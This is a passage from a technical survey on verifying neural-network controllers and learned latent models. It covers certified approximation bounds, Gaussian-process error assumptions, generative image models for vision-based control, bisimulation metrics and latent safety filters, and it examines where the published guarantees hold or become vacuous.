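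|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant in each piece | 1.97 | 73 | 16 | 33 |
| Linear in each piece | 0.12 | 24 | 4 | 86 |
| Smooth curve | 0.08 | 1 | 266 | 368 |

The constant rule has the simplest dynamics, but its large error allows the abstraction to reach many more states, so the analysis takes longer than with the linear rule. To limit this effect, Edwards and colleagues first use the solver to certify an error bound for the whole region, then try to certify a smaller one in each piece. If the smaller bound fails in a piece, the original one still holds there.

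The experiments also included a larger, six-dimensional version of the water tank. Certifying it took more than five minutes on average, and three runs exceeded the half-hour limit. The example is easier than its dimension suggests, because five of its six equations are linear. The bound is also coarse, with a certified total error of 1.30. Each of the six rates of change varies over a range of length 1, so guessing the middle of each range would be wrong by at most 0.5 per rate, or 3.0 in total. On a four-dimensional tank, where the same guess gives 2.0, the piecewise-constant networks did worse, averaging 2.57. This is probably because gradient descent doesn't work on step functions, and the random search used instead works poorly in higher dimensions.

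The error condition applies to each state separately, so a verifier can split the region into boxes and check them on separate processors. Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, use this kind of parallel check with simple linear models that have proven error bounds. They report certifying compressed networks and an autoencoder for predicting trajectories, which earlier methods couldn't handle. The number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the dimension.

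Once a solver has certified the bound, we need to trust only the equations and the solver, which may have bugs or make rounding errors.

### With measurements only

A solver cannot compare N with f if the equations for f are unknown. In *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian start from measured pairs of a state and the next state. They compress the state with an encoder. Their transfer theorem requires the latent abstraction to include every real transition, so they need an error bound for the latent dynamics.

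Compression creates a difficulty even without learning error. Suppose the state is (x, y), the next state is (x + y, 0.1x − y), and the encoder keeps only z = x + y. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have z = 1, but the next z is 1.1 for the first and 0 for the second. No single prediction can be right for both, so the latent dynamics must give a *set* of possible next values for each z.

Reed and colleagues require the encoder to be a convex neural network with strictly increasing activation functions and full-rank weight matrices. They prove that all the states with the same latent value then form one connected set, and that their successors also form a connected set in latent space if the concrete dynamics are continuous. An ordinary ReLU encoder can map two separate regions to the same latent value. An interval that covers the successors of both regions would then include a gap that the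 system never enters. The method would still be sound, but less precise.

To learn the set, they add a hidden coordinate c to the latent state, and each value of c picks out one possible successor. A *Gaussian process* then predicts the next latent state from z and c. This is a method of regression that gives two numbers at each point, a prediction μ and a width σ, which is small near measurements and grows away from them. A *kernel* determines how much a measurement at one point tells us about the value at another. For noise-free measurements of a function f, the error bound is, in its simplest form,

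|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ B·σ(x) for every x,

where B is an upper bound on the *norm* of f. The norm is a single number, defined by the kernel, which is larger for functions that are tall or bend sharply. If B is correct, this bound is a worst-case guarantee, with no probability attached.

For each z, the method takes the interval between the lowest and highest predictions over all c and widens it by the largest error bound. The widened intervals determine the transitions of an ordinary grid abstraction of the latent space, which a model checker can explore. The method labels a cell unsafe if any unsafe state might map into it, and labels it part of the goal only if every state that might map into it is a goal state.

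### The 26-dimensional robot

In the largest example, a robot crosses a room with obstacles, controlled by a neural network that receives 24 laser distance readings and the direction to the goal. The readings and the robot's position make 26 numbers, which the encoder compresses to two. Building the abstraction took about 104 minutes on average. The model checker proved that the robot safely reaches the goal from about 48% of the latent space. The percentage of starting positions may be different, because the encoder may stretch some parts of the room and shrink others.

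The system's dimension also makes the result sound more impressive than it is. In a room with fixed obstacles, the robot's position determines all 24 readings, so the system has only two degrees of freedom. Similarly, a smaller six-dimensional example has three redundant coordinates. Finding this simpler structure automatically is still valuable. On the six-dimensional system, verification with a conventional grid took 51 minutes and proved reachability only for states already in the goal. With the latent abstraction, it took about 30 minutes and proved that the goal is reachable from every state.

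The results are conservative, as they should be. After Reed and colleagues added an obstacle to the six-dimensional example, they simulated runs from cells that the model checker had marked as certain to fail. Only about 40% of the runs hit the obstacle. The others missed it but passed through its enlarged image in latent space.

That enlarged image depends on a sampling argument. The method encodes 500,000 random states from the unsafe region, draws the smallest convex shape around the results, and widens it by a margin that should, with probability 1 − δ, cover anything the sample missed. The formula seems to make this margin too small in general. For example, if the unsafe region is a ball of radius 1 in 26 dimensions and the encoder keeps only two coordinates, the true image is a disc of radius 1. The farthest of 500,000 random points typically lands only about 0.8 from the centre, so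 the margin should be about 0.2, but the formula gives less than 0.0002. The robot example may avoid this problem because its sampling uses known relations between position and readings, which leaves far fewer dimensions to cover. A neural network verifier could also compute a guaranteed enclosure of the image, but this would take more computation.

### The assumed bound on the norm

The error bound for the dynamics depends on B, the assumed upper bound on the norm of the true function. Measurements can refute a value of B but never confirm it. The smallest norm of any function that passes through the data is √(yᵀK⁻¹y), where y is the vector of measured values and K is the matrix of kernel values between the measured points. If this norm is larger than B, then B is too small. If not, B may still be too small, because the true function may vary sharply between the measurements.

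Suppose the kernel is the common squared-exponential, e^(−(x−x′)²/2), and the true function is f(x) = 5e^(−x²/2), a bump of height 5 whose norm is exactly 5. If the measurements nearest the peak are at −4 and 4, both are about 0.0017, and the smallest norm that fits them is about 0.002. An engineer who sees this and picks B = 1 seems to have left a margin of several hundred times. But at x = 0 the prediction is almost 0 and σ is almost 1, so the claimed error bound is about 1 and the actual error is about 5.

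In an abstraction with cells of width 1, the true next state would then lie several cells beyond the last cell the abstraction allows. The abstraction would omit this transition, and the model checker could report "safe" for a system that crashes. The stated confidence of at least 99.99% would not account for this error, because δ covers only the sampling of regions, not the choice of B.

Reed and colleagues write that a known method can bound B given only a Lipschitz constant for the dynamics. That constant can come from the Lipschitz constants of the encoder and the concrete system, or from samples. But samples alone can't confirm a Lipschitz constant, so for an unknown system the constant has to come from outside knowledge, such as a top speed.

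A Lipschitz constant isn't even enough for the squared-exponential kernel, which the paper's experiments use. A bump of height 1 and the same width as the kernel has norm 1. If the bump is 30% narrower, its steepest slope is still only about 0.87, but its norm is infinite. The paper acknowledges that this kernel admits only a very restricted class of functions. It argues that some function in the class comes within, say, 10⁻¹⁰ of the true function f, and it verifies that function instead. Such a function exists for any continuous f, but if f lies outside the class, the norms of ever closer approximations grow without limit. So the argument makes it fairly harmless to assume that f belongs to the class, but it gives no usable value for B.

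The robot's dynamics violate the smoothness assumption. A laser reading jumps when the beam moves past the edge of an obstacle, so the true dynamics have no Lipschitz constant there. The paper notes that the hidden coordinate c can connect the two sides of the jump, so that the abstraction includes everything in between. This is a sensible way to cover a jump, but the connecting function still needs a justified value of B.

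Researchers can make the assumption less risky by testing the model on new transitions, since a single error larger than B·σ(x) refutes B. They can also collect enough data to keep the error bound small even with a very generous B. With σ = 0.001 everywhere, B = 100 gives an error bound of 0.1. It would also help to report how the verified share of the state space changes as B increases, because the exact value of B matters little if a safety result still holds when B is a hundred times larger.

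### With camera images

An aircraft's motion on the ground follows simple equations, but a vision-based controller receives images, and no equation gives the images a camera might produce at a given position. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) point out in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* that there is not even a statement to prove, because "every image with a car 5 metres ahead" has no precise mathematical meaning.

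In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) replace the camera with a network that generates images. Their controller steers a Cessna along a runway at 5 metres per second. A neural network takes a wing camera's image, shrunk to 8 by 16 greyscale pixels, and estimates the plane's distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ. The controller then sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ.

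The image generator takes the true p and θ, plus two numbers that stand for whatever else affects the image, such as where the dashes of the centreline fall. It comes from a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), in which one network learns to produce images while another learns to tell them from real ones. The training data are 10,000 images of a 200-metre stretch of runway in a flight simulator. The verifier couldn't handle this generator, so Katz and colleagues trained a simpler network to imitate it.

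Connecting the generator to the controller gives a single network, small enough to verify, that turns four numbers into a steering angle. The analysis divides the values of p and θ into 16,384 cells, and for each cell a verifier computes the smallest and largest steering angle over all states in the cell and all values of the two extra numbers. The known equations of motion then determine which cells the aircraft can reach next. The analysis proves that the aircraft stays on the runway from most starting states. If it starts on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, it settles near the centreline within 16 seconds. The analysis is inconclusive for some starts near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards.

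The proof covers every image the generator can make, so it applies to the real aircraft only if the generator can make every image the camera could take at a given state. Katz and colleagues test this by computing the distance from each training image to the closest image the generator can make for the same state. A distance of 1 corresponds to one pixel changing from white to black. The distances were mostly small, and the worst match had a slightly wrong angle in the runway's edge line. But the test uses the generator's own training images, which all come from one stretch of one simulated runway, so it doesn't show whether the generator can match images taken in rain or at another time of day.

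The researchers also had some freedom in choosing which images the proof covers, and they narrowed the set after seeing their first results. Those results showed strange artefacts when the extra numbers were near the ends of their range, from −1 to 1. The researchers therefore cut the range to between −0.8 and 0.8, which removes 36% of the possible combinations. The cut seems reasonable, because it barely worsened the match to the training images.

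A proof can still hold if the generated images differ slightly from real ones. If every real image were within distance r of a generated one, and the controller's output had a Lipschitz constant L, widening each range of steering angles by L·r would be enough. But one can measure r only for the images in a data set, not for every image a camera might take.

### Better proofs and better generators

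Later work has improved the proofs more than the match between generated and real images. Cai and colleagues treat several steps of driving as one large network, which avoids rounding the reachable states up to whole cells after every step. On the taxiing problem, the older method's final set of reachable states is 175% larger than theirs. They also study a car that must brake for an obstacle, and say that safety with generated images doesn't guarantee safety in the real world.

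Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, improve both the verifier and the generator. In a GAN, the extra numbers have no physical meaning, so nobody can tell what conditions a given range of them covers. Akinwande and colleagues instead train their generator with known physical quantities, such as lighting, as inputs, so the range of those inputs describes the conditions the proof covers. In the braking problem, they divide the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. The similarity score in the table compares generated images with simulator images not used in training, and identical images score 1.

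| Generator | Verifier | Similarity | Proved safe | Unsafe run found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey GAN | Cai and colleagues | 0.449 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Grey GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 0.449 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 0.823 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

Most of the unsafe runs have little to do with vision, because even with the benchmark's maximum braking, the car can't stop in time from about 32% of the starting states.

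The new verifier decides every cell for the grey GAN, using 1,043 GPU-hours. The proof is impressive, but the GAN is a poor stand-in because it reproduces the average brightness of the scene and loses most of its structure. With the better generator, 1,825 cells are still undecided, nearly all because the verifier hasn't reached them yet. That result also required a change to the controller. The original network for estimating distance uses attention, the mechanism behind transformers, which takes a lot of computation to verify. Akinwande and colleagues replaced it with a simpler but less accurate type of network, whose average error is 0.38 metres instead of 0.17.

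Their images come from a driving simulator, and they state that no formal guarantee relates the generator to the camera. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) has the same limitation. Its generator produces exactly one image for each state, and its training penalises errors that would change the controller's action. Across four benchmarks, its images lead to actions 1.6 to 16.9 times closer to the real ones than a GAN's images do. This seems a better target than pixel accuracy, because an error in how a cloud looks is harmless if the steering stays the same. The computed sets of reachable states are also up to 637 times smaller. Part of that reduction may come from leaving out variation in lighting and weather, which makes a proof easier but less relevant to real conditions.

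As a next step, the paper suggests statistically bounding the difference between the simulated and real runs. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) takes this kind of statistical approach. It replaces the claim about every image with one that data can support.

The alternative is to avoid learning the images. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) splits a scene into its objects, computes how each one moves and turns in the image as the state changes, and recombines them with a guaranteed range for every pixel. The resulting sets of reachable states are sound, but the test scenes are simple computer drawings, such as a pole balancing on a cart. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) uses the physics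 of how images form to obtain certified error bounds for a camera's position relative to a known flat target. Both methods treat the camera as a system with known equations. That may be practical for a drone landing on a printed marker, but there are no such equations for a runway with skid marks and changing light.

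## Bisimulation metrics and the latent models built on them

*Bisimulation* precisely defines which differences between states an abstraction can ignore, such as the shape of the clouds for a controller that steers by camera. A *bisimulation metric* measures how much the other differences matter. Researchers use both to train encoders for systems without known equations. One line of work also uses them to bound the error in applying a model checker's result for a latent model to the concrete system.

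### States that behave alike

A bisimulation groups states. Two states can share a group only if every action earns the same reward in both and gives both the same probability of moving into each group. When the safety property depends on labels such as "crashed", the two states must also have the same label. Two camera images of a car at the same position, under different clouds, can share a group as long as the clouds affect neither the rewards nor where the car goes next. An abstraction with one state per group then predicts rewards and labels exactly for any policy that acts the same way in every state of a group.

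Learned models never match this exactly. Suppose a machine never fails in condition x, while in condition y it fails with probability 0.001 at each step. Bisimulation separates x from y just as it would if the probability were 0.5. A bisimulation metric replaces this yes-or-no answer with a distance. For a fixed policy, the distance d satisfies

d(x, y) = |r(x) − r(y)| + γ·W_d(P(x), P(y)).

Here r(x) is the average reward in x and P(x) is the distribution over next states. W_d is the Wasserstein distance, with d(a, b) as the distance for moving probability from state a to state b.

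The unknown distance d appears on both sides of the equation, so we find it by repetition. We start with d = 0 for all pairs, compute the right-hand side, use the result as the new d, and continue. Each round multiplies the largest gap between any two candidate distances by at most γ, so every starting point leads to the same answer, the *fixed point* of the equation.

This distance bounds differences in value. If V(x) is the expected discounted reward from x, then

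|V(x) − V(y)| ≤ d(x, y).

The proof is by induction on the same rounds. With no steps left to run, both values are 0. If the inequality holds for runs of n steps, using d after n rounds, then it also holds for runs of n + 1 steps. The first reward contributes at most |r(x) − r(y)| to the difference. The remaining n steps contribute at most γ·W_d, which follows from pairing the next states so that their expected distance under d is as small as possible. The sum of these two bounds is the value of d after n + 1 rounds.

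Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, also use a version of the metric based on labels. The distance is 1 if two states have different labels, and otherwise γ·W_d. It bounds the difference in the discounted probability of reaching a labelled state such as a failure. For the machine above, d = γ(0.001 + 0.999d), which is 0.09 at γ = 0.99 and equals the difference between the two discounted failure probabilities. A small distance doesn't mean that two states have similar probabilities of eventually failing, because without the discount the machine is certain to fail eventually in condition y and never fails in condition x.

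### Learned distances

Computing d for every pair of camera images is infeasible, so researchers train an encoder φ so that the distance between φ(x) and φ(y) approximates d(x, y). The training target is the difference between two sampled rewards plus γ times the distance between the next latent states, which are often predicted by a learned model. The network therefore learns partly from its own current estimates.

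The value inequality holds for the exact d and not for the learned distance d̂. Suppose d̂ satisfies the fixed-point equation to within η for every pair of states. Then d̂ differs from d by at most η/(1 − γ), and the inequality weakens to

|V(x) − V(y)| ≤ d̂(x, y) + η/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99, an η of 0.01 adds 1 to the bound. Training doesn't establish even that bound, because it lowers only the average mismatch.

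*Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) lists further gaps between theory and practice. The fixed-policy metric describes the current policy, but the sampled rewards come from stored data that earlier policies collected. The learned transition model also has errors. Other training objectives, such as improving the policy, also affect the encoder.

Some gaps are visible in the published code. Two of the five methods that Luo and colleagues examined replace the reward difference with a *Huber distance*, which for differences below 1 is half their square, so a reward difference of 0.1 counts as 0.005. Two states that the system never leaves, with rewards of 0 and 0.1 at each step, differ in value by 10 at γ = 0.99. Even if everything else were exact, the distance between them would be 0.5, so the inequality would fail by a factor of 20. A third method, SimSR,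 measures latent distance as 1 minus a cosine, which is never more than 2, while the exact distance can reach 100 with rewards between 0 and 1. These choices may make training more stable, but the theorem does not cover the resulting distances.

### Collapse and explosion

The fixed-point equation also caps the distance between any two states at the largest difference in reward divided by 1 − γ. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, credit this bound to Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021) and apply it to tasks with sparse rewards. If every reward so far has been 0, the exact distance between any two states is 0. An encoder that maps every image to the same point then fits the metric perfectly, so better training can't prevent this *collapse*.

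Liang and colleagues replace the actual rewards with samples from a learned reward predictor whose uncertainty never falls below a set minimum. They prove that the expected size of the zero-reward region then stays above 0 and, when the reward term has weight 1, is at most (2/√π)·σ/(1 − γ), where σ is the standard deviation of the prediction error. For σ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this limit is about 11.

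Liang and colleagues aim to help agents explore, and a nonzero distance may be enough for that, but it isn't enough for safety. If the predictor expects a reward of 0 and is equally uncertain everywhere, the new reward term is the same for every pair of states, so every pair ends up the same distance apart. The theorem rules out a distance of 0 but doesn't make the distance informative. In practice, they train the predictor on rewards summed over several steps, which adds information when a reward is only a few steps away.

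Embeddings can also *explode*. In the exact equation, the next states can't be further apart than the largest distance between any two states, and γ shrinks that distance. A learned transition model has no such limit. If it predicts next latent states that are 1.1 times as far apart as the current ones, then at γ = 0.99 the target grows by about 9% each time the network is trained to match it. After 100 rounds, the distances are about 5,000 times as large. DBC-normed prevents this by rescaling latent states to stay within the size that the range of rewards allows.

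### Failures that the metric cannot see

A bisimulation metric measures only differences in rewards or labels, now or later. Suppose a warehouse robot earns a reward for each parcel it delivers. In one state, it will pass a metre from a worker, and in another, it will run over the worker's foot and drive on. If the robot still delivers its parcels on time and the accident changes no reward or label, the exact distance between the two states is 0. An encoder trained perfectly on this metric may give them the same latent state, in which case no check of that latent state can tell them apart.

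With a correct "contact with a person" label, the distance is 1 once contact has happened and close to 1 just before. But somebody has to write a program that recognises contact from sensor data, and that program becomes part of the trusted base. A penalty in the reward also works, although a small penalty for a rare accident produces only a small distance.

Research on these metrics often has the opposite aim, to make encoders ignore distractions. Luo and colleagues define task-irrelevant noise as anything that changes independently of the agent's actions and the task-relevant state, and doesn't affect the reward. If workers walk about without reacting to the robot and the reward doesn't depend on them, their positions are noise by this definition, and a perfect encoder would delete them.

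### A comparison of five methods

Most earlier papers judged a learned metric by how much reward the agent collected. Luo and colleagues tested five metric-learning methods on 20 simulated control tasks whose observations are lists of numbers and 14 whose observations are images. They added various kinds of noise, such as random numbers or background videos, which gave 370 combinations of task and noise. The two baselines were SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and DeepMDP, which adds training to predict the reward and the next latent state but uses no metric.

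To test the encoders more directly, they defined a *denoising factor*. Take pairs of observations that show the same underlying state with different noise, and let p be their average latent distance. Let n be the average latent distance between random pairs. The denoising factor is

(n − p)/(n + p).

If p is 0.2 and n is 1, the factor is 0.67. A perfect encoder scores 1, and one that can't distinguish the two kinds of pair scores 0.

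SimSR did best on most of the number-based tasks, and RAP, another metric method, did best on most of the image-based ones. The metrics themselves seem to explain little of this. On six number-based tasks, Luo and colleagues also tried *layer normalisation*, which rescales the encoder's output to a standard mean and spread. These are the average rewards per episode over the six tasks, out of a possible 1,000.

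| Method | Learns a metric | Without layer normalisation | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | no | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | no | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | yes | 226 | 312 |
| DBC-normed | yes | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | yes | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | yes | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | yes | 776 | 772 |

With this one change, DeepMDP matches the best metric method. SimSR already includes a similar normalisation. It also trains its encoder to predict the next latent state, and its performance depends heavily on that objective.

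The clearest evidence comes from an experiment that isolated the metric by training a separate encoder on the metric objective alone, while an ordinary SAC agent collected the data. Encoders trained this way filtered out some noise, but less than encoders trained only to predict their own next latent state. Adding a metric objective to that prediction objective generally brought no improvement.

The study covers simulated movement tasks, and none of its measures concerns safety. It also never compares a learned distance with the exact one, which is almost impossible to compute for such large state spaces. But it weakens the case for learning the metric at all, because predicting rewards and next latent states works about as well. The errors of those predictions are also easier to measure.

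### DeepMDP and its two losses

Gelada and colleagues introduced DeepMDP in 2019 with a theory that bounds the difference in value by those prediction errors. The *reward loss* ε_R is the average difference between the actual reward and the latent model's reward. The *transition loss* ε_P is an average Wasserstein distance between two distributions over the next latent state. The first comes from taking a step in the concrete system and encoding the result, and the second comes from encoding the current state and taking the step in the latent model. Both losses are averaged versions of the one-step error ε.

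Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez adapt this theory to latent models with finitely many states, which a model checker can explore. They treat any two different latent states as being at distance 1, so the Wasserstein distance becomes total variation. For rewards, they prove that the average difference in value between a concrete state and its latent state is at most

(ε_R + γKε_P)/(1 − γ),

where K bounds how much values can vary between latent states. For the discounted probability of failure, the average difference is at most

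γε_P/(1 − γ).

The factor γ/(1 − γ) is the usual one for discounted errors. The average is over the concrete states that the policy visits in the long run. The result also holds for other events defined by labels, such as reaching a goal without passing through an unsafe state.

If we treat the concrete and latent systems as unconnected parts of one larger system, the same expression bounds the average bisimulation distance between a concrete state and its latent state. The transfer condition is thus that this average distance is small, which is weaker than the previous section's condition that the error bound hold in every state of a region.

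### From a trained policy to a model checker

The method starts with a policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. Running this policy produces the data for a *variational autoencoder*, a network that compresses its input into a random code and learns to reconstruct the input from that code. Here the code is a string of 9 to 16 bits, which gives 512 to 65,536 latent states. Some of the bits are copies of the labels, so a failed state never shares a latent state with a working one.

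The training also produces a *distilled* policy, which imitates the original one but takes only the latent state as input. Distillation is necessary because the original policy may act differently in two concrete states that share a latent state, so it cannot run in the latent model alone. The guarantees apply only to the distilled policy.

A model checker can then compute the failure probability by *value iteration*. It first assigns 1 to every failed latent state and 0 to the others. It then repeatedly replaces the number at each working state with γ times the average of the numbers at its possible next states, until the numbers stop changing. The number at the starting state is the discounted probability of failure in the latent model.

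The variational version was hard to train. It tended to map all inputs to one or two latent states, and the researchers needed several measures to prevent this. A low transition loss doesn't rule out such a collapse, because a model with a single latent state predicts the next latent state perfectly. The distilled policy's performance is a better check, since a policy that always sees the same latent state can't balance a pole.

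The latent transition model was also too simple, because it predicted each bit independently. *Wasserstein Auto-Encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) gives an example with one bit for "goal" and another for "unsafe". The system moves to the goal with probability 1/2 and to one of two unsafe states with probability 1/4 each. The best model with independent bits gives probability 1/4 to states that are both goal and unsafe, although none exist, and only 3/16 to the true goal state. Its one-step error is 9/16 even with unlimited data.

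The 2023 version predicts the bits one after another, each depending on those before it. It also puts the reward and transition losses directly into the training objective, whereas the variational version minimised a substitute for them. It distilled policies up to ten times faster, and its losses were generally as low or lower. The distilled policies collected about as much reward as the originals.

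### The measured losses

In the 2021 experiments, the measured transition loss was mostly between 0.2 and 0.6. Delgrange and colleagues describe these losses as upper bounds on the average bisimulation distance, but under their theorem, the losses must first be multiplied by γ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, this gives bounds of 20 to 59, well above 1, the largest possible difference between two probabilities.

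The Wasserstein version has the same problem. The next table gives the results for γ = 0.99, with the error bound in the last column.

| Task | Latent states | Reward loss | Transition loss | Discounted failure probability in the latent model | Bound on its average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.005 | 0.400 | 0.032 | 39.6 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.014 | 0.382 | 0 | 37.8 |
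| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.035 | 0.649 | 0.002 | 64.3 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.021 | 0.131 | 0.070 | 13.0 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.027 | 0.540 | 0.035 | 53.4 |

Every bound in the last column is vacuous. For the mountain car, the model checker computes a failure probability of 0, but under the theorem the true probability could still be anything from 0 to 1. The transition loss would have to be about 0.0005 to bound the average error by 0.05.

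The model checker's result is about the starting state, and even a small average error wouldn't guarantee a small error there. To get a bound for one state, we divide the average bound by the share of time the system spends in that state. If episodes last 200 steps and always begin in the same state, the bound for that state is 200 times the average bound. In a continuous system, a single state may have probability 0, in which case the theorem gives no bound for it.

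This doesn't show that the computed failure probabilities are wrong. Delgrange and colleagues also compared the total discounted reward in the latent model with the average from actual runs. The differences ranged from 0.04 for LunarLander to 4.3 for Pendulum. This comparison is useful evidence about reward, but it doesn't test the failure probabilities.

### Testing the sampling bound

The transition loss is hard to measure because it compares two distributions for the same concrete state, and an agent in a continuous system rarely sees a state twice. DeepMDP avoided the problem by assuming a deterministic system. Delgrange and colleagues instead measure a quantity that is never smaller than the true loss. At each step, they take the probability that the latent model gave to the latent state that came next and subtract it from 1, then average the results over all steps.

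For random systems, this can be much too high. Suppose the next latent state depends on a fair coin flip, and the model correctly gives each side a probability of 1/2. The true transition loss is 0, but the measured loss is 0.5 whichever side comes up. At γ = 0.99, the perfect model gets an error bound of 49.5, and more data doesn't lower it.

This effect probably explains little of why the bounds in the table are vacuous. In a deterministic system, each state and action lead to a single latent state, and the total variation distance between that outcome and the model's prediction is exactly 1 minus the probability the model gave it. The measured loss therefore equals the true loss. The standard versions of CartPole, MountainCar, Acrobot and Pendulum are deterministic apart from the resets between episodes, so their losses of 0.38 to 0.65 are probably real one-step errors.

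Those errors can come from the coarseness of the encoder. For example, a car might always take ten steps to cross a region that the encoder treats as one latent state. That state doesn't record how far the car has got, so the best-fitting latent model gives it a 10% chance of leaving at each step, with a transition loss of 0.18. The average crossing time is right, but the latent car has a 4% chance of still being in the region after 30 steps, which is impossible for the real one. Such a model may correctly predict whether the car ever leaves but be badly wrong about when, and the loss alone doesn't show which properties the model preserves.

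The test also needs enough data. According to the 2021 paper, the measured average is within η of its long-run value, with probability at least 1 − δ, after

T ≥ ln(4/δ)/(2η²)

steps. (The papers write ε for this tolerance.) For η = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, about 22,000 steps are enough, which sounds cheap. But the factor γ/(1 − γ) also multiplies the tolerance, and at γ = 0.99 a tolerance of 0.01 in the loss becomes 0.99 in the failure probability. That makes the guarantee almost vacuous even if the measured loss is 0. To reduce this part of the bound to 0.01, η must be about 0.0001, which takes about 215 million steps.

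Testing the policy directly would take less data. By the same type of inequality, about 18,400 independent episodes are enough to estimate its failure probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. At 200 steps each, that is 3.7 million steps, and the estimate has no model error. The latent model still has an advantage in principle, because one bound on its loss covers every property later expressed with the same labels. Delgrange and colleagues stress this benefit, but it requires a bound that isn't vacuous.

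### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem requires the concrete system to be *ergodic*, which means that under any given policy it settles into the same long-run distribution over states wherever it starts. The proof uses this to bound D, the average error in the failure probability. The states one step later have the same long-run distribution and therefore the same average error, so D ≤ γ(ε_P + D). Solving for D gives the bound.

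Training in a simulator meets the ergodicity assumption because each episode ends with a reset, but a physical robot may break permanently and so violate it. Without ergodicity, the guarantee covers only the sets of states that the system can enter and never leave. If the robot eventually breaks in every run, the guarantee may cover only the states in which it is already broken.

The encoder must also preserve the labels. In a simulator, where a program can read the exact position of a pole or a car, copying the label bits is enough. On a real system, the labels may come from a classifier that makes mistakes, and the theorem has no term for the classifier's errors.

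The third assumption, made in the proof, is that successive steps of a run are independent. The formula for T requires independent draws from the long-run distribution, but a car's position at one step is close to its position at the next. If a robot typically stays in one room for 10,000 steps, it may visit only two or three rooms in 22,000 steps, so the stated confidence is not justified for a single run. One remedy is to use only steps far enough apart to be nearly independent. If that means every hundredth step, the run must be 2.2 million steps long instead of 22,000.

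### When the policy changes

All these losses are averages over the states that one policy visits, so the bound no longer applies when a new policy visits different states. Even replacing the original policy with the distilled one requires a new measurement, because the training data come from the original policy and the bound depends on the average loss under the distilled one. Delgrange and colleagues therefore run the distilled policy in the environment and measure the loss again.

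An exact fixed-policy metric has the same limitation. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two states in which a policy earns a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, using partly different actions. The metric assigns them a distance of 0, which is correct for that policy because its average reward is the same in both. Under a new policy, however, the two states may be very different.

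Zhang and colleagues replace the difference between the two average rewards with the average difference between two separately sampled rewards. In the example this is 1/2, so the distance between the two states is positive. But it is also 1/2 when we compare one of the states with itself, so a positive distance no longer shows that two states behave differently. The new distance still bounds differences in value, though only for the given policy.

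Changing the policy slowly can preserve a guarantee during learning. If the new policy never makes any action more than C times as likely as the old one did, the probability of a particular run can grow by at most a factor of C per step. If the average loss was ε at every step under the old policy, the discounted total was ε/(1 − γ), and under the new policy it is at most Cε/(1 − γC). At γ = 0.99, a C of 1.005 roughly doubles the total. A C of 1.01 multiplies it by about 100, and for anything much larger this argument gives no bound.

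Deep SPI (safe policy improvement), which Delgrange and others proposed in 2025, takes this general approach. It learns a world model and a policy together. It restricts each update to policies close to the current one, and it trains the encoder with reward and transition losses on data from the current policy. The theory relates those losses to how far the new policy could fall short of the expected improvement. Each update needs fresh data, so the guarantee covers only one small policy change at a time.

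In this field, "safe" means only that the new policy is unlikely to earn much less reward than the old one. If the reward function doesn't penalize running over a worker's foot, such accidents can become more frequent even though every update counts as a safe improvement.

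## What the encoder throws away

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez copied exact safety labels into their latent states, but a robot that works from camera images usually has no such labels. Its encoder keeps whatever was useful in training, and may map a safe situation and a dangerous one to the same latent state. If it does, a *latent safety filter*, which allows or blocks actions based on the latent state, cannot distinguish the two situations.

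### Safety filters on latent states

A safety filter checks every action that a robot's ordinary policy proposes. It lets the action through if the robot can still avoid failure afterwards, and otherwise substitutes a safer one. Engineers traditionally compute such filters from equations of motion. That works for collisions, but it is hard to write an equation for spilling. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy moved the computation into the latent space of a world model in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025). One of their robots had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any.

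A classifier ℓ(z) first learns from labelled images to give negative values to latent states that show a failure. A *safety value* V then also covers failures that haven't happened yet. If the world model is deterministic, V satisfies

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over actions a of V(z′)},

where z′ is the latent state that the world model predicts after action a. V is negative if the robot has already failed, or if every action leads to failure later. Once the robot has yanked up the bottom of the bag, for example, the Skittles will fall whatever it does next. Reinforcement learning inside the world model approximates V, so the robot doesn't have to spill thousands of bags. At run time, the filter takes over when V gets close to zero.

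The filter reduced safety violations by 63.6% compared with a policy trained by imitation. But Nakamura and colleagues note that even a perfectly computed V would assure safety only relative to the training data, because the robot avoids failure in its own representation of the world.

A *barrier function* φ is an alternative to V. It is positive in the safe region, and the policy must keep φ′, the rate of change of φ, at or above −kφ for some constant k > 0. The closer φ gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so if φ starts positive, it never becomes negative.

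### One fibre, one verdict

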